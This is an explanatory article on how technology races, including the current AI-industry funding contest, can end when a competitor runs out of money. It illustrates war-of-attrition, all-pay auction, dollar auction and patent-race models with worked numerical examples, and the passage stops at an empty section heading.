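# Technology races decided by running out of resources

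## How a technology race can be lost without a breakthrough

In November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion before fees in its first public sale of shares, according to its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that this was the largest such sale on record. In early December, its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still trying to close a $20 billion private funding round (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

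Neither company had won or lost for good at that point. But both spend heavily to stay near the frontier, the most advanced level any competitor has reached. A company that can't pay for the next step has to stop, even if its researchers are on the right track.

A technology race is a contest in which rivals spend to reach or hold a technical lead whose value falls if another gets there first. The rivals may be firms or states, and the same mathematics often applies to both. For example, *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models rivals who invest to stay in the competition, and lists Cold War defence spending and competition between technology companies among its applications. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The second part of that assumption makes the contest a race, because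 without it a firm would lose nothing when a rival finished first.

A breakthrough is the discovery or product that would settle the race on technical grounds. Some people inside AI companies expect the race to end only this way. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports raising worries about high costs and interchangeable products with current or former OpenAI staff. They answered that none of this mattered because OpenAI would be first to artificial general intelligence. Smith compares this answer to Pascal's Wager and points out that Yahoo and BlackBerry led young industries and then lost them. Those examples show that an early lead can vanish, but not that money was the reason, since a leader with plenty of money can also lose to better products.

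### Four endings and a test

A competitor's race can end in four ways. A rival may make the breakthrough, which leaves nothing to win. The competitor may stop from exhaustion, when it would otherwise continue but has run out of money, credit, tax capacity, power or equipment. It may quit from discouragement, when it still has money but the chance of winning no longer justifies the cost. Or its priorities may change, when its chances are the same but its owners or government now want something else more.

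Economists have mostly used separate models to study the different ways a race can end. Fudenberg and Koh review work on patent races, in which competitors spend on research for a chance of discovery and the first to succeed takes the prize. They also review work on competitors who give up once they fall behind, and on wars of attrition, in which each side spends resources to stay in and the last to quit takes the prize.

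All the endings without a breakthrough look much the same from outside, with spending falling, staff leaving and the programme closing. To identify exhaustion, one has to ask whether the loser would have continued if someone had offered it more money on ordinary terms, meaning that the provider expects to get the money back with a normal return. Without that condition the test would be worthless, because a large enough gift would keep almost anyone in almost any race.

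Corporate finance uses a similar test. *Financial Constraints, the User Cost of Capital and Corporate Investment in Australia* (2005), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a firm as financially constrained if an increase in its retained earnings would raise its investment. Outside money usually costs a firm more than using its own profits, partly because outsiders know less about the business. A little more cash would not change investment at a firm with few good projects, which pays for them all out of profits, or at a firm with a great many, which raises outside money despite the cost. A constrained firm falls between these two. It has spent all its own cash, and its remaining projects would be profitable if funded internally but not with outside money, so it would invest any extra cash in them. Such a firm stays in business but does less than it would like, whereas exhaustion is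 the extreme case in which the shortage stops the work altogether.

Low spending is poor evidence that a firm is close to running out of money. Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, re-examined 49 manufacturers that earlier researchers had classed as financially constrained because they paid low dividends and their investment closely tracked their cash flow. They read what each firm's management had written about its funds in each year from 1970 to 1984. The firm's ability to find money to invest more was in question in only 15 percent of firm-years (one firm in one year). Hewlett-Packard was one of the 49, and its 1982 annual report attributed its slower growth to the depressed economy at a time when its cash position was growing. The 15 percent figure doesn't apply to young companies that lose money every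 month, because the sample consisted of manufacturers with fifteen years of continuous records. The method is still useful for such companies, since blaming a competitor's cutback on lack of money requires first checking what funds it could still have drawn on.

Heavy spending doesn't show that a firm is safe, because a firm may well spend faster than ever shortly before it has to stop. Cleary, Povel and Raith (2007) argue that once a firm's own funds are low enough, a further fall makes it invest more, and they report strong support for this in company data. The Australian paper tested for a different pattern, a hump-shaped relationship between funds and investment, and found no compelling evidence of one, so the shape of the relationship is not settled.

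### The test on three invented cases

A competitor's budget is the most it can spend in the race, including what it can still borrow or raise. Suppose a chip designer has $400 million in the bank, its next chip will cost $900 million, and its owners sell the firm to a larger company. The bank balance alone doesn't show whether the firm could have paid for the chip. If the owners had asked every likely investor for the missing $500 million and raised nothing, they sold because they could see exhaustion coming. If investors had offered the money and the owners preferred to sell, the reason was discouragement if they no longer believed in the chip, or a change of priorities if they still did.

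Suppose a government closes its crewed space programme and moves the money to flood defences. Most governments can raise a tax or sell bonds at the going rate, and if this one could have done so but chose not to, it changed its priorities. If lenders had already refused it credit and its taxes already brought in all they could, it had exhausted its public budget, and the need for flood defences only affected which programme it cut first. The test includes the condition about ordinary terms to separate these cases. Without it, every cancelled programme would count as exhaustion, since a government with more money might have paid for both.

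The test works less well for a firm whose lenders leave because its product is behind. A hypothetical battery maker needs $1 billion to finish a product that will bring in $4 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The lenders first put the chance of success at 40 percent, which makes the expected revenue $1.6 billion, so they lend. Then a rival shows a better battery. The lenders cut their estimate to 20 percent, which lowers the expected revenue to $800 million, and they stop lending. The managers put the chance at 30 percent, which makes the expected revenue $1.2 billion, so they would continue if they could get funding.

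It is unclear whether the project failed because it ran out of money. On the managers' figures, a sound project ended for lack of funds, while on the lenders' figures, the battery failed on technical grounds and no loan on ordinary terms was possible for a project like this one. Nobody can rerun the project to find out whose figures were right. Even someone who knew the true odds could not fully separate the technical and financial causes, because both were necessary. The lenders would have stayed if the battery had been better, and the work would have continued if a lender had been more patient. Each cause also worsens the other, since a firm that is short of money runs fewer experiments, falls further behind, and looks worse to the next lender.

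Researchers who study company accounts face the same difficulty. *Financial Constraints, the User Cost of Capital and Corporate Investment in Australia* warns that a link between a firm's cash flow and its investment does not necessarily show that the firm is financially constrained, because cash flow is also a sign of future profits. OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn are a current example, though the company remains in the race. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that investors disliked the pace of spending and the opaque accounts, and that the company had lost ground to Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, links the smaller target to a sell-off across AI companies. If a competitor does drop out under such conditions, the evidence will probably show only that lack of money and lost ground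 both contributed.

### What can run out, and what only slows a competitor down

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment, lists three things the company needed to meet demand: compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), distribution and capital. The list includes both a physical limit, compute, and a financial one, capital, which behave differently.

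Cash is the simplest limit, since a firm either has it or doesn't. Credit tends to get more expensive as a firm's debt and risk of default grow, until no project could earn enough to cover the interest. When investors turn against a whole industry, even a sound company may be unable to sell shares at a price its owners will accept. A state's budget is limited by what it can tax, what it can borrow, and what its legislature will vote for. Physical inputs can be a limit even when there is enough money. A company with billions in the bank may still have to wait years for a power connection, and a state under an export ban may find no seller of the machines it wants.

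Some of these limits are stocks, such as a bank balance, which run down with use. Others are flows, which cap how much a competitor can do per month. *Budget-Constrained Multi-Battle Contests* (Cheng, Chen and Hon, 2016) studies contests that involve only stocks. Two players fight a series of battles, every bid comes out of a budget, and the first to collect a set amount of value wins. A player with 100 units who spends 40 on the first battle has 60 for all the rest. Cheng, Chen and Hon include research races among their examples and calculate how large one budget must be, relative to the other, to guarantee a win.

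A one-gigawatt power supply is a flow, meaning that it delivers as much next year as this year. A competitor that uses no more than this can continue indefinitely, though more slowly than it would like. It has to stop only if the flow falls below the minimum its work requires.

Delays can still use up a stock of resources such as cash. Suppose a project takes 12 months with full electrical power and 18 months with two-thirds of it, and salaries and rent come to $50 million a month regardless of speed. The power shortage adds six months and $300 million. A firm that had budgeted for 12 months may then run out of cash, and its accounts will show a money problem although the cause was a power shortage.

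### Burn rate and runway

Burn rate is how much more cash an organization spends than it earns per month or year. Runway is how long its available money will last at the current burn rate, calculated by dividing the money by the burn rate. A hypothetical laboratory that holds $6 billion, spends $700 million a month and earns $200 million a month has a burn rate of $500 million a month, so its runway is 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 months. A bank's binding promise of another $1.5 billion would add three months.

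The formula assumes a steady burn rate, which is a strong assumption in a race. Dina reported that OpenAI expected in December to burn about 80 percent more cash in 2026 than it had forecast. If the invented laboratory's burn starts at $500 million a month and rises by $50 million every month, it will have used $5.4 billion after eight months, and the $6 billion will run out during the ninth. The laboratory could extend its runway to 24 months by halving its burn rate from $500 million to $250 million a month, but it would do less research each month.

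In a technology race, the date a competitor runs out of money acts as a deadline. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes a patent race in which discoveries come at random times, more effort shortens the expected wait, and a discovery after a fixed date earns nothing. When money is limited, the deadline instead depends on how fast the competitor spends. Working faster shortens the expected wait for a discovery, but it also makes the money run out sooner.

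### Some vocabulary for the models

The chance of beating such a deadline depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the laboratory's hazard rate of discovery is 5 percent a month, it has a 95 percent chance of making no discovery in a given month. Its chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent, in 12 months, and about 34 percent in eight months. A hazard rate can also describe the chance of a disaster or a rival's exit.

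The other terms come mostly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each competitor, in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own plan. Suppose two firms must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay in a market for a final month. Staying costs $100 million. A firm that stays alone wins $300 million, but if both stay, neither wins anything. It is an equilibrium for the first firm to stay and the second to quit, because the first makes $200 million and the second would lose $100 million if it stayed too. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and these amounts don't determine which firm stays and makes the profit.

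In a third equilibrium, both firms use a mixed strategy, which means they choose among actions at random with set probabilities. If each firm quits with probability one-third, a firm that stays has a one-third chance of gaining $200 million and a two-thirds chance of losing $100 million. Its average gain is zero, the same as from quitting, so neither firm can do better by changing its plan. The probabilities can represent each firm's uncertainty about the other's resolve or cash reserves, rather than executives literally choosing at random.

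Backward induction means solving a problem from its last decision to its first. For example, a product might be worth $600 million and take two stages of work, the first costing $300 million and the second $500 million. A firm that had finished the first stage would go on, because it would spend $500 million to get $600 million. But both stages together cost $800 million, so a firm that reasons this way would never start. Backward induction is harder with several competitors, because each must also predict how the others will reason at every later step.

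A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. If the firm had started the same product expecting it to be worth $1 billion, and the estimate fell to $600 million only after the firm had spent $300 million on stage one, it should still finish. It would lose $200 million overall by finishing and $300 million by quitting. A firm that stays in at an overall loss is therefore not necessarily being stubborn, and two rivals can both keep paying long after each regrets having entered.

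## The war of attrition and the effect of a fixed budget

When two rivals regret entering a race but both keep spending, each is waiting for the other to quit. The theory of such contests began with animals. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) studied displays, in which two animals threaten each other without touching until one gives way and loses. For example, two birds may display over a territory too small for both. Displaying uses energy and delays breeding, for exactly as long for the winner as for the loser.

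Economists apply the same rules to firms and governments. Two competitors want a prize worth V to each of them, and each pays c per year while both remain. When one quits, the other takes the prize and both stop paying, but neither gets back what it has spent. The original game has no budget limit, so neither competitor can run out of money.

### Why nobody can plan a fixed quitting date

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, staying costs $10 billion a year, and everyone knows that competitors in such contests quit after three years. A competitor that stayed for three years and a day would win every time, so competitors would stop quitting at three years. If both competitors instead planned on six years, each would pay $60 billion for an even chance of winning $100 billion. That chance is worth only $50 billion, so either would do better to leave on the first day.

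Maynard Smith showed that a random plan can be stable. Suppose a competitor is deciding whether to stay for one more short period of length dt. Staying costs c × dt. The rival quits during that period with probability h × dt, where h is the rival's hazard rate of quitting, in which case the competitor gains V. Staying is better if hV is greater than c, and quitting is better if it is less. A competitor will leave the choice to chance only if hV equals c, so h = c/V. The same reasoning applies to the other competitor, so in this equilibrium each quits at the constant hazard rate c/V. The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) proves that no other plan in this game is evolutionarily stable, meaning safe from displacement by rare newcomers who behave differently.

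With the figures above, each competitor's hazard rate is 10/100, or 10 percent a year. Either can end the contest, so the two rates add up to 20 percent, and the expected length is 1/0.2 = 5 years. Each competitor spends $50 billion on average, so together they spend $100 billion, the whole value of the prize. Each wins half the time, so its expected winnings are also $50 billion and its expected gain is zero. Economists use the term rent dissipation for the loss of a prize's value through competitors' spending, and here the loss is complete.

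The length of individual contests varies widely around the average. The chance that both competitors are still competing after t years is e^(−2ct/V), or about 37 percent at five years and 14 percent at ten. Because the hazard rate is constant, a contest that has already lasted ten years still lasts another five on average.

An expected gain of zero does not necessarily leave a competitor with nothing, because V is the difference between the value of winning and the value of losing. Maynard Smith gave this explanation after admitting that the zero gain looks absurd, since animals that used up all the energy they won in fighting would starve. A bird that loses a territory settles somewhere worse, and V is the difference in value between the two places. The same applies to firms. If a laboratory would be worth $140 billion after winning a race and $40 billion to a buyer after losing it, V is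 $100 billion, and a competitor with an expected gain of zero still expects to come away with $40 billion.

Maynard Smith also concluded that a contestant gains nothing by revealing how long it will stay in the contest. He compared this with a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied widely in length and the eventual loser behaved much like the eventual winner until near the end. The fish study is weak evidence about companies, but the same reasoning applies to them, since a company about to quit also has reason to hide it.

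### Unequal prizes and too many equilibria

In the random equilibrium, the competitor that values the prize more is, strangely, more likely to quit first. Suppose competitor A values the prize at $200 billion and competitor B at $100 billion, and staying costs each $10 billion a year. A is willing to leave its choice to chance only if B quits at a rate of 10/200, or 5 percent a year, and B only if A quits at a rate of 10/100, or 10 percent a year. Because A quits at twice B's rate, it quits first in two contests out of three.

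The prediction follows from the model, because each competitor's hazard rate has to keep its rival indifferent between staying and quitting, and so depends on the rival's prize. But few people believe it. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium quirky and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling in 1989 and suggested that the weaker player should concede at once. The equilibrium is also fragile. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, show that every equilibrium with random quitting disappears when the players' running profits fluctuate at random and their payoffs from leaving differ, however small the fluctuations and differences are.

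The game has other equilibria even without such changes. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out the full set. In the simplest, one competitor quits at once because it expects the other to stay indefinitely. Either competitor can be the one that quits, even the one that values the prize more. A continuous range of equilibria lies between these extremes, in which one competitor has some chance of quitting on the first day and, if it doesn't, each then has a constant rate of quitting. They add that if the contest has a last possible date, the equilibria with random quitting usually require the two competitors to be alike, which is rare in economic applications.

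With so many equilibria, something outside the payoffs may decide who gives way. Maynard Smith proved that any difference both contestants can see, such as who arrived first, can settle a contest even if it doesn't affect who could last longer. In an experiment he cites, Hans Kummer left a male and a female hamadryas baboon together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. Kummer then let the second male in, and the newcomer avoided a fight. When Kummer used another female and reversed the males' roles, the male that had given way kept the female, so strength can't explain the result. If firms treat an early lead in the same way, a latecomer may drop out even though the leader is no stronger or richer.

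### Hidden strength and shrinking markets

Competitors usually know their own costs and hopes better than their rivals', but this private information alone doesn't determine who leaves. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that the game still generally has a continuum of equilibria.

Fudenberg and Tirole found a single equilibrium in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986), which models two firms in a declining industry that don't know each other's costs. As Myatt explains, they allowed for the possibility that a firm is efficient enough to stay profitable forever, even with its competitor present. Such a firm never quits, so neither firm can count on outlasting the other. The longer both stay, the more likely each thinks it is that the other has low costs, and the less efficient firm gives up first.

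Myatt applied a similar idea to rivals with different reputations by adding a small chance that a player is unable to quit or by setting a distant time limit. In the limit, as that chance approaches zero or the time limit recedes, the player perceived as weaker quits at once, even if it values the prize more. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that even small differences in perceived strength end the war quickly, and that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. A player could therefore benefit from having accounts that are hard to read. These results also make long wars of attrition hard to explain. Myatt accepts this and argues that the usual models don't effectively explain why concessions take so long.

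Being large can be a disadvantage in such a contest. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) considered two firms in a shrinking market, each of which must either run its whole plant or close it. They found that, if the firms are otherwise alike, the larger one leaves first. For example, suppose both firms lose money from year three if both stay. As the only firm, the large one could cover its costs until year six, while the small one, with less capacity to fill, could do so until year ten. The large firm will therefore leave by year six whatever the small firm does. The small firm would lose $10 million a year until then, or $30 million in all, but would then earn $80 million alone, so it will wait. The large firm can foresee this, and since staying would bring it only three years of losses, it leaves in year three.

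That result does not depend on the firms' cash reserves. The large firm may have far more cash than the small one, but it still leaves because the market will stop supporting a large plant before it stops supporting a small one.

### Budgets that both competitors know

Now suppose the prize is worth $3 billion to each of two competitors, staying in the race costs each $1 billion a round, and their budgets are $5 billion and $4 billion. Backward induction shows that the budgets decide the contest, even though both are larger than the prize and neither competitor would set out to spend its whole budget to win it.

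If both competitors reach round five, the poorer one has spent everything and has to stop, while the richer one pays its last $1 billion and collects $3 billion. The richer competitor will therefore stay in during round four whatever its rival does, because at worst it pays for two more rounds and comes out $1 billion ahead from that point on. The poorer competitor knows this, so it would quit in round four rather than pay $1 billion and win nothing.

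The same reasoning applies in round three. The richer competitor knows its rival will quit in round four at the latest, so it needs to pay for at most two more rounds, and it stays. The poorer competitor would therefore quit in round three, and by the same argument in rounds two and one. So it leaves in round one without paying anything, and the richer competitor gets a $3 billion prize for $1 billion.

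No competitor runs out of money in this contest, but a shortage of money can still decide it. A competitor that quits with $4 billion in the bank would have stayed in if an extra $2 billion had made it the richer one. By the test of whether more money would have changed the outcome, the shortage caused it to quit, though an observer might well conclude that it had lost interest.

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, proved a general result for contests in which two bidders take turns, can raise their totals only by the smallest unit of money, and know everything about each other. If at least one budget is finite, the contest has a single equilibrium, in which the bidder with the larger budget wins at once, whatever the prize is worth to each. If the budgets are equal, the order of play determines the winner.

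The bidder with the larger budget wins, no matter how small the difference. A bidder with $5,000 beats one with $4,999 as surely as they would beat one with $10. This result should raise suspicion because it depends on thousands of steps of reasoning that each bidder must trust the other to follow.

### The dollar auction and how the less keen bidder can win

The proof's language of bids and turns comes from a game that Martin Shubik described in 1971. In his dollar auction, two people bid for a dollar, the higher bidder gets it, and both pay what they bid. *The Dollar Auction Game* (2005), a set of UMBC course notes, describes a version closer to a technology race. Two players take turns paying $1 or more to a bank until one stops, and the other then receives $100. A player who has paid $60 and faces a rival at $61 loses $60 by stopping, while a few dollars more might win $100. The rival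 faces the same choice on the next turn, so the payments can climb past $100.

Limited budgets remove this trap, at least for perfectly rational bidders. According to *Spiteful bidding in the dollar auction*, Barry O'Neill proved in 1986 that if budgets are finite and nobody chooses at random, only one player ever bids. The winning bid depends irregularly on the budgets.

Suppose the prize is $1, bids go up in nickels, and each bidder has $2.85. A bidder will add at most 95 cents at any turn, because adding $1 to win $1 gains nothing. A bidder who has reached $1.90 can jump to $2.85 on the next turn and end the auction, so whoever gets to $1.90 first will win. By the same logic, whoever gets to 95 cents first can safely go on to $1.90. The first bidder therefore opens with 95 cents, the other does not bid, and the winner makes five cents. If each bidder has one nickel more, these thresholds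 become $1.95, $1.00 and five cents, so the first bidder opens with five cents and makes 95 cents. This trivial change in budgets takes rent dissipation from almost complete to almost zero, but an onlooker sees a single unopposed bidder in both cases.

Leininger (1989) re-examined the game in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*. *Spiteful bidding in the dollar auction* credits him with showing that escalation can be justified despite O'Neill's result.

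Wolfgang Leininger also used the dollar auction to model competition for patents. In *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Leininger, 1988), an established firm and an entrant compete for a patent that is worth more to the established firm. He found that the entrant can still win and make a profit. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that the version he published in 1991 already contained results very similar to most of theirs.

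The explanation depends on large commitments, such as building a whole plant at once. Blanchenay (2012), in *Jumb-bidding and Budget constraints in All-Pay Auctions*, illustrates it with two bidders who will add at most 4 and 5 units per turn, because those are the largest whole amounts below what the prize is worth to them. Past bids are sunk, so each turn brings the same decision again. If both raise as aggressively as they can, their totals go up like this:

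| Turn | First bidder, adds at most 4 | Second bidder, adds at most 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | would have to pass 20, so stops | wins |

With unlimited budgets, the first bidder sees that it would lose this climb and never starts, so the second bidder, which values the prize more, wins without paying anything. But suppose the second bidder has only 18 units and the first has more. The second bidder can no longer reach 20. After the first bidder's 16, it can bid at most 18, and the first bidder can beat that by raising its own bid 3 units. The second bidder would now lose the climb, so it gives up once the first bidder makes a large enough opening bid, despite valuing the prize more.

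That opening bid can be large. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the first bidder values the prize at 10.5 and has 20 units, while the second values it at 13.5 and has 15. They calculate that the first bidder must open with 3 units, which Blanchenay corrects to 4. Blanchenay is right because the second bidder could respond to an opening bid of 3 by jumping to 13. The first bidder would then need to bid 14 to stay in, adding 11 units for a prize it values at 10.5.

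Leininger concluded that access to research loans is important to how a patent system works. In his model, a patent can go to the firm with better credit even when another firm would earn more from it. Better credit could also decide a technology race without either side showing signs of financial distress.

### Budgets that the rival cannot see

Once budgets are secret, players can visibly run out of money. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* (Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu, 2023) models a contest in which each player has either a small or a large budget, known only to that player. In the equilibrium the paper selects, players with more money always fight. A player with less money may quit early. It may also keep fighting to look rich, hoping that its rival will give up first, but it can do this only until its money runs out.

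Formulas in their proofs show how often a competitor runs out of money. Take the earlier race, with a prize of $100 billion and a cost of $10 billion a year. Suppose a small budget is $50 billion, enough for five years, and each competitor believes the other has a 30 percent chance of having a larger one. Suppose also that if both had the larger budget, the second competitor would hold out slightly longer. The first competitor then quits on the first day in about 51 percent of contests. In another 31 percent, one of the two quits during the next five years. In 9 percent, both have the larger budget and the first quits soon after year five. In the last 9 percent or so, the second competitor has been bluffing and its money runs out, so even with secret budgets, only about one contest in eleven ends in exhaustion.

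Huangfu and colleagues also found that changes in inequality can make the war longer or shorter, which they describe as consistent with empirical findings. In this example, their formulas give an expected length of about half a year if the first competitor has a 10 percent chance of being rich. The expected length rises to about 3.1 years at 60 percent, because the first competitor then seldom gives up on the first day. It drops to about 1.6 years at 70 percent, because the second competitor then looks like the weak one and gives up on the first day about half the time.

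In the next version of the model, budgets can take any value within a range. If the chance of a rival's running out rises steadily as the contest goes on, competitors with budgets below a certain cutoff quit while they still have money. Those with budgets above it fight until they have none, because late in the contest rivals are running out so fast that it always seems worth waiting a little longer.

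For example, suppose budgets in the same race are spread evenly between zero and $200 billion. The cutoff is then about $159 billion. A competitor with $100 billion quits after about 6.9 years, with about $31 billion left. A competitor runs out of money only if both budgets are above the cutoff, which happens in about 4 percent of contests. The competitors that run out are therefore among the best funded, and most of the poorly funded ones quit years earlier with money left.

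A budget is binding if it makes a competitor quit earlier than it would have chosen to, and slack if the competitor would never have reached it. Hwang and Koh (2024), in *Wars of attrition with spending constraints*, study two players with different prizes, costs and budgets who choose their quitting times at random within those budgets, and show that the equilibrium depends on whether each player's budget is binding or slack. The original game gives a rough idea of which budgets matter. With a prize of $100 billion and a cost of $10 billion a year, a competitor's random plan would take its spending past $50 billion 61 percent of the time, but past $300 billion only 5 percent of the time. A $50 billion budget therefore changes the game considerably, while a $300 billion budget is close to having no limit.

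So far, quitting has saved money, because the competitor could spend what was left on something else. That isn't always true when a competitor chooses its budget in advance. A company may build a plant that is useful only for the race, or a legislature may vote funds that an agency loses if it doesn't spend them. In the extreme case, the whole budget is sunk on the first day, so the competitor has no reason to set aside more than it means to use or to stop before the money is gone. Like a quitting date, the size of the budget has to be unpredictable, because a rival who could predict it would set aside slightly more.

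### When a competitor actually runs out

Neither competitor will run out of money if both budgets are known and fixed, unspent money keeps its value, and both competitors reason correctly. When a competitor does run out in a real race, one of these conditions probably did not hold. The budgets may have been hidden, the poorer competitor may have hoped for new money, or somebody may have made a mistake.

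It is plausible that competitors don't fully know each other's budgets. Huangfu and colleagues point to considerable evidence that trade unions build up strike funds before wage bargaining and hint that the funds are large. Hinting at this would make little sense if employers already knew the funds' size. A listed company has to publish how much cash it holds, but outsiders don't know how much its lenders would add in an emergency. Circuit City, an American electronics chain, went bankrupt after more than ten years of price competition with Best Buy. Both companies were listed, so secret cash is unlikely to explain the long contest, but neither could have known from the other's accounts how long the other's suppliers and lenders would be patient.

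In the worked examples, however, hidden budgets alone produced visible exhaustion in at most 9 percent of contests. Myatt's results and those of Huangfu and colleagues both imply that a competitor that looks clearly weaker will usually leave at the start. Hidden budgets can explain some cases of exhaustion between well-matched rivals, but would have trouble explaining a race in which weak competitors regularly fight until they run out of money.

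Uncertainty about new funding is enough to keep both competitors in a race until one runs out of money, even if neither has any secrets from the other. In the example of the $3 billion prize, suppose the poorer competitor has enough money for one more round, which costs each side $1 billion. With probability q, an investor will then supply so much money that the richer competitor gives up. Otherwise the poorer competitor is finished and its rival takes the prize. The poorer competitor stays if its expected prize, q × $3 billion, is more than the $1 billion cost, so q must be above one-third. The richer one stays if (1 − q) × $3 billion is more than $1 billion, so q must be below two-thirds. Between these values, it is sensible for both to stay, and the poorer competitor runs out of money more than a third of the time.

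When each round costs little relative to the prize, even a small chance of rescue justifies staying in. In the $100 billion race, another month costs about $0.83 billion, so the poorer competitor should stay if its monthly chance of a decisive rescue is above 0.83 percent, even though the rescue usually won't come. Uncertain refilling is therefore the most plausible explanation for most public failures, provided that rescues sometimes happen, which depends on how investors and governments behave.

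The evidence of mistakes comes mostly from the laboratory. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* reports experiments with a small dollar auction in which most people, including experienced managers, ended up bidding more than €10 for €10. Some of those bids may have been reasonable at the time, because a bidder about to lose €9.50 can sensibly add another euro; their mistake was then getting into that position. The experiments support the view that people don't reason backward from the end in the way the theory requires, but they don't show that a finance director with months to think would do the same.

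The known-budget result can also fail when the poorer competitor makes no mistake. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, Agastya and McAfee list contests that went on although one side was visibly much richer, including Microsoft against Netscape, the United States in Vietnam and France in Algeria. They describe the richer side as having a large budget but facing serious political harm from a long war. Backward induction makes the poorer side quit only if it is sure that the richer side will stay until its money runs out. If the richer side might leave for another reason, such as an election or a new chief executive, the poorer side may gain by waiting. By the formula from the original game, it should keep fighting whenever it estimates the rival's hazard rate of leaving to be above c/V, which is 10 percent a year in the $100 billion race.

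## Patent races in which the money may run out first

Spending in a war of attrition only keeps a competitor in the contest longer, while spending in a patent race also gives it a chance of making the discovery that ends the contest. A competitor may therefore win a patent race even against a rival it could never outlast.

### Races in which past work does not count

The simplest models treat discovery as a matter of chance. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that each firm's spending gives it a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of making the discovery in the next moment never changes, and that the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Economists call such a race memoryless because a firm that has searched for ten years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started.

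Suppose competitor A has hazard rate a and competitor B has hazard rate b. The chance that neither has made the discovery after t years is e^(−(a+b)t). When the discovery comes, A makes it with probability a/(a+b). A's chance of having won by time t is therefore

a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)).

If A's hazard rate is 20 percent a year and B's is 10 percent, A eventually wins two races out of three but has only a 40 percent chance of winning within three years.

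Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, so none of them can run out of money halfway. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), firms pay continuously until someone makes the discovery, which is closer to a burn rate. This change makes a firm spend more when it has more rivals, whereas in Loury's model it spends less. Strong rivals make it less valuable to still be searching next year, so a firm gains more by finishing this year.

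Leaving aside any initial fee, Lee and Wilde's formula for a firm's expected profit is (hV − x)/(a + h + r). Here V is the prize, h is the firm's own hazard rate, x is its yearly spending, a is now the combined hazard rate of its rivals, and r is the interest rate. Because rivals appear only in the denominator, they can reduce an expected profit but can't turn it into a loss. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the interest rate is 5 percent, and a firm spends $10 billion a year for a hazard rate of 20 percent. Its expected profit is about $22 billion against an equal rival and about $4 billion against a rival with ten times the hazard rate.

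### Why rivals may spend too much

Rivals usually spend more than they would if they worked together, because each ignores how its own success harms the other. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives an example with two identical firms, using a model Jennifer Reinganum developed in the early 1980s. Scaled up to a prize of $23 billion, each firm spends about $1.4 billion a year for a hazard rate of 17 percent, and the discovery takes three years on average. If the firms shared the prize and set their spending together, each would spend about $0.36 billion a year, and the discovery would take nearly six years on average. Rivalry makes the race worth about 12 percent less to the two firms combined. The war of attrition is much more wasteful, since it can use up the whole prize.

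The result depends on the loser getting nothing. In Doraszelski's second example, the loser can copy the discovery at once and earn as much as the winner. Each firm then prefers to let the other pay for the research, and its hazard rate is 7 percent, compared with 13 percent if the firms cooperated.

The pace of research that is best for two firms may also be too slow for society. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study in which Edwin Mansfield and colleagues estimated that 17 industrial innovations had a median return of 56 percent to society but only 25 percent to the innovators. Racing firms do more research than is best for society only if the waste outweighs such benefits to others. The waste can come from the number of firms as well as from each firm's spending. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that too many firms may enter, so that total research is excessive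 even when each firm does less than is desirable.

### Adding a runway

None of these models limits a competitor's budget, but a limit is easy to add. Suppose A's money never runs out, while B has enough for T years. B runs out of money if neither competitor makes the discovery by then, which happens with probability e^(−(a+b)T). If the hazard rates a and b are both 20 percent a year, this probability is 45 percent when B has money for two years and 14 percent when B has money for five.

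When B has a two-year runway, the other 55 percent of races end in a discovery while both competitors are still searching, and each is first in half of them. A also wins the 45 percent of races in which B runs out of money, because A can keep searching until it succeeds. A's chance of winning is therefore 27.5 + 44.9, or about 72 percent, although its researchers are no better than B's. A five-year runway would raise B's chance from 28 to 43 percent.

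The assumption that A's money will last is a strong one, because A still needs another five years on average after B drops out. If A's money lasts only five years from the start of the race, both competitors run out before either makes the discovery in about a quarter of races.

In a memoryless race, B's prospects are the same on the last day of its runway as on the first. If the race was worth entering, it is still worth continuing, so B stops only because it has run out of money. A lender who accepted B's figures would have as good a reason to lend at the end as at the start, so it is rather puzzling that B cannot borrow more. The lender must have come to doubt the figures, or must doubt that B would repay.

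### Whether to spend slowly or all at once

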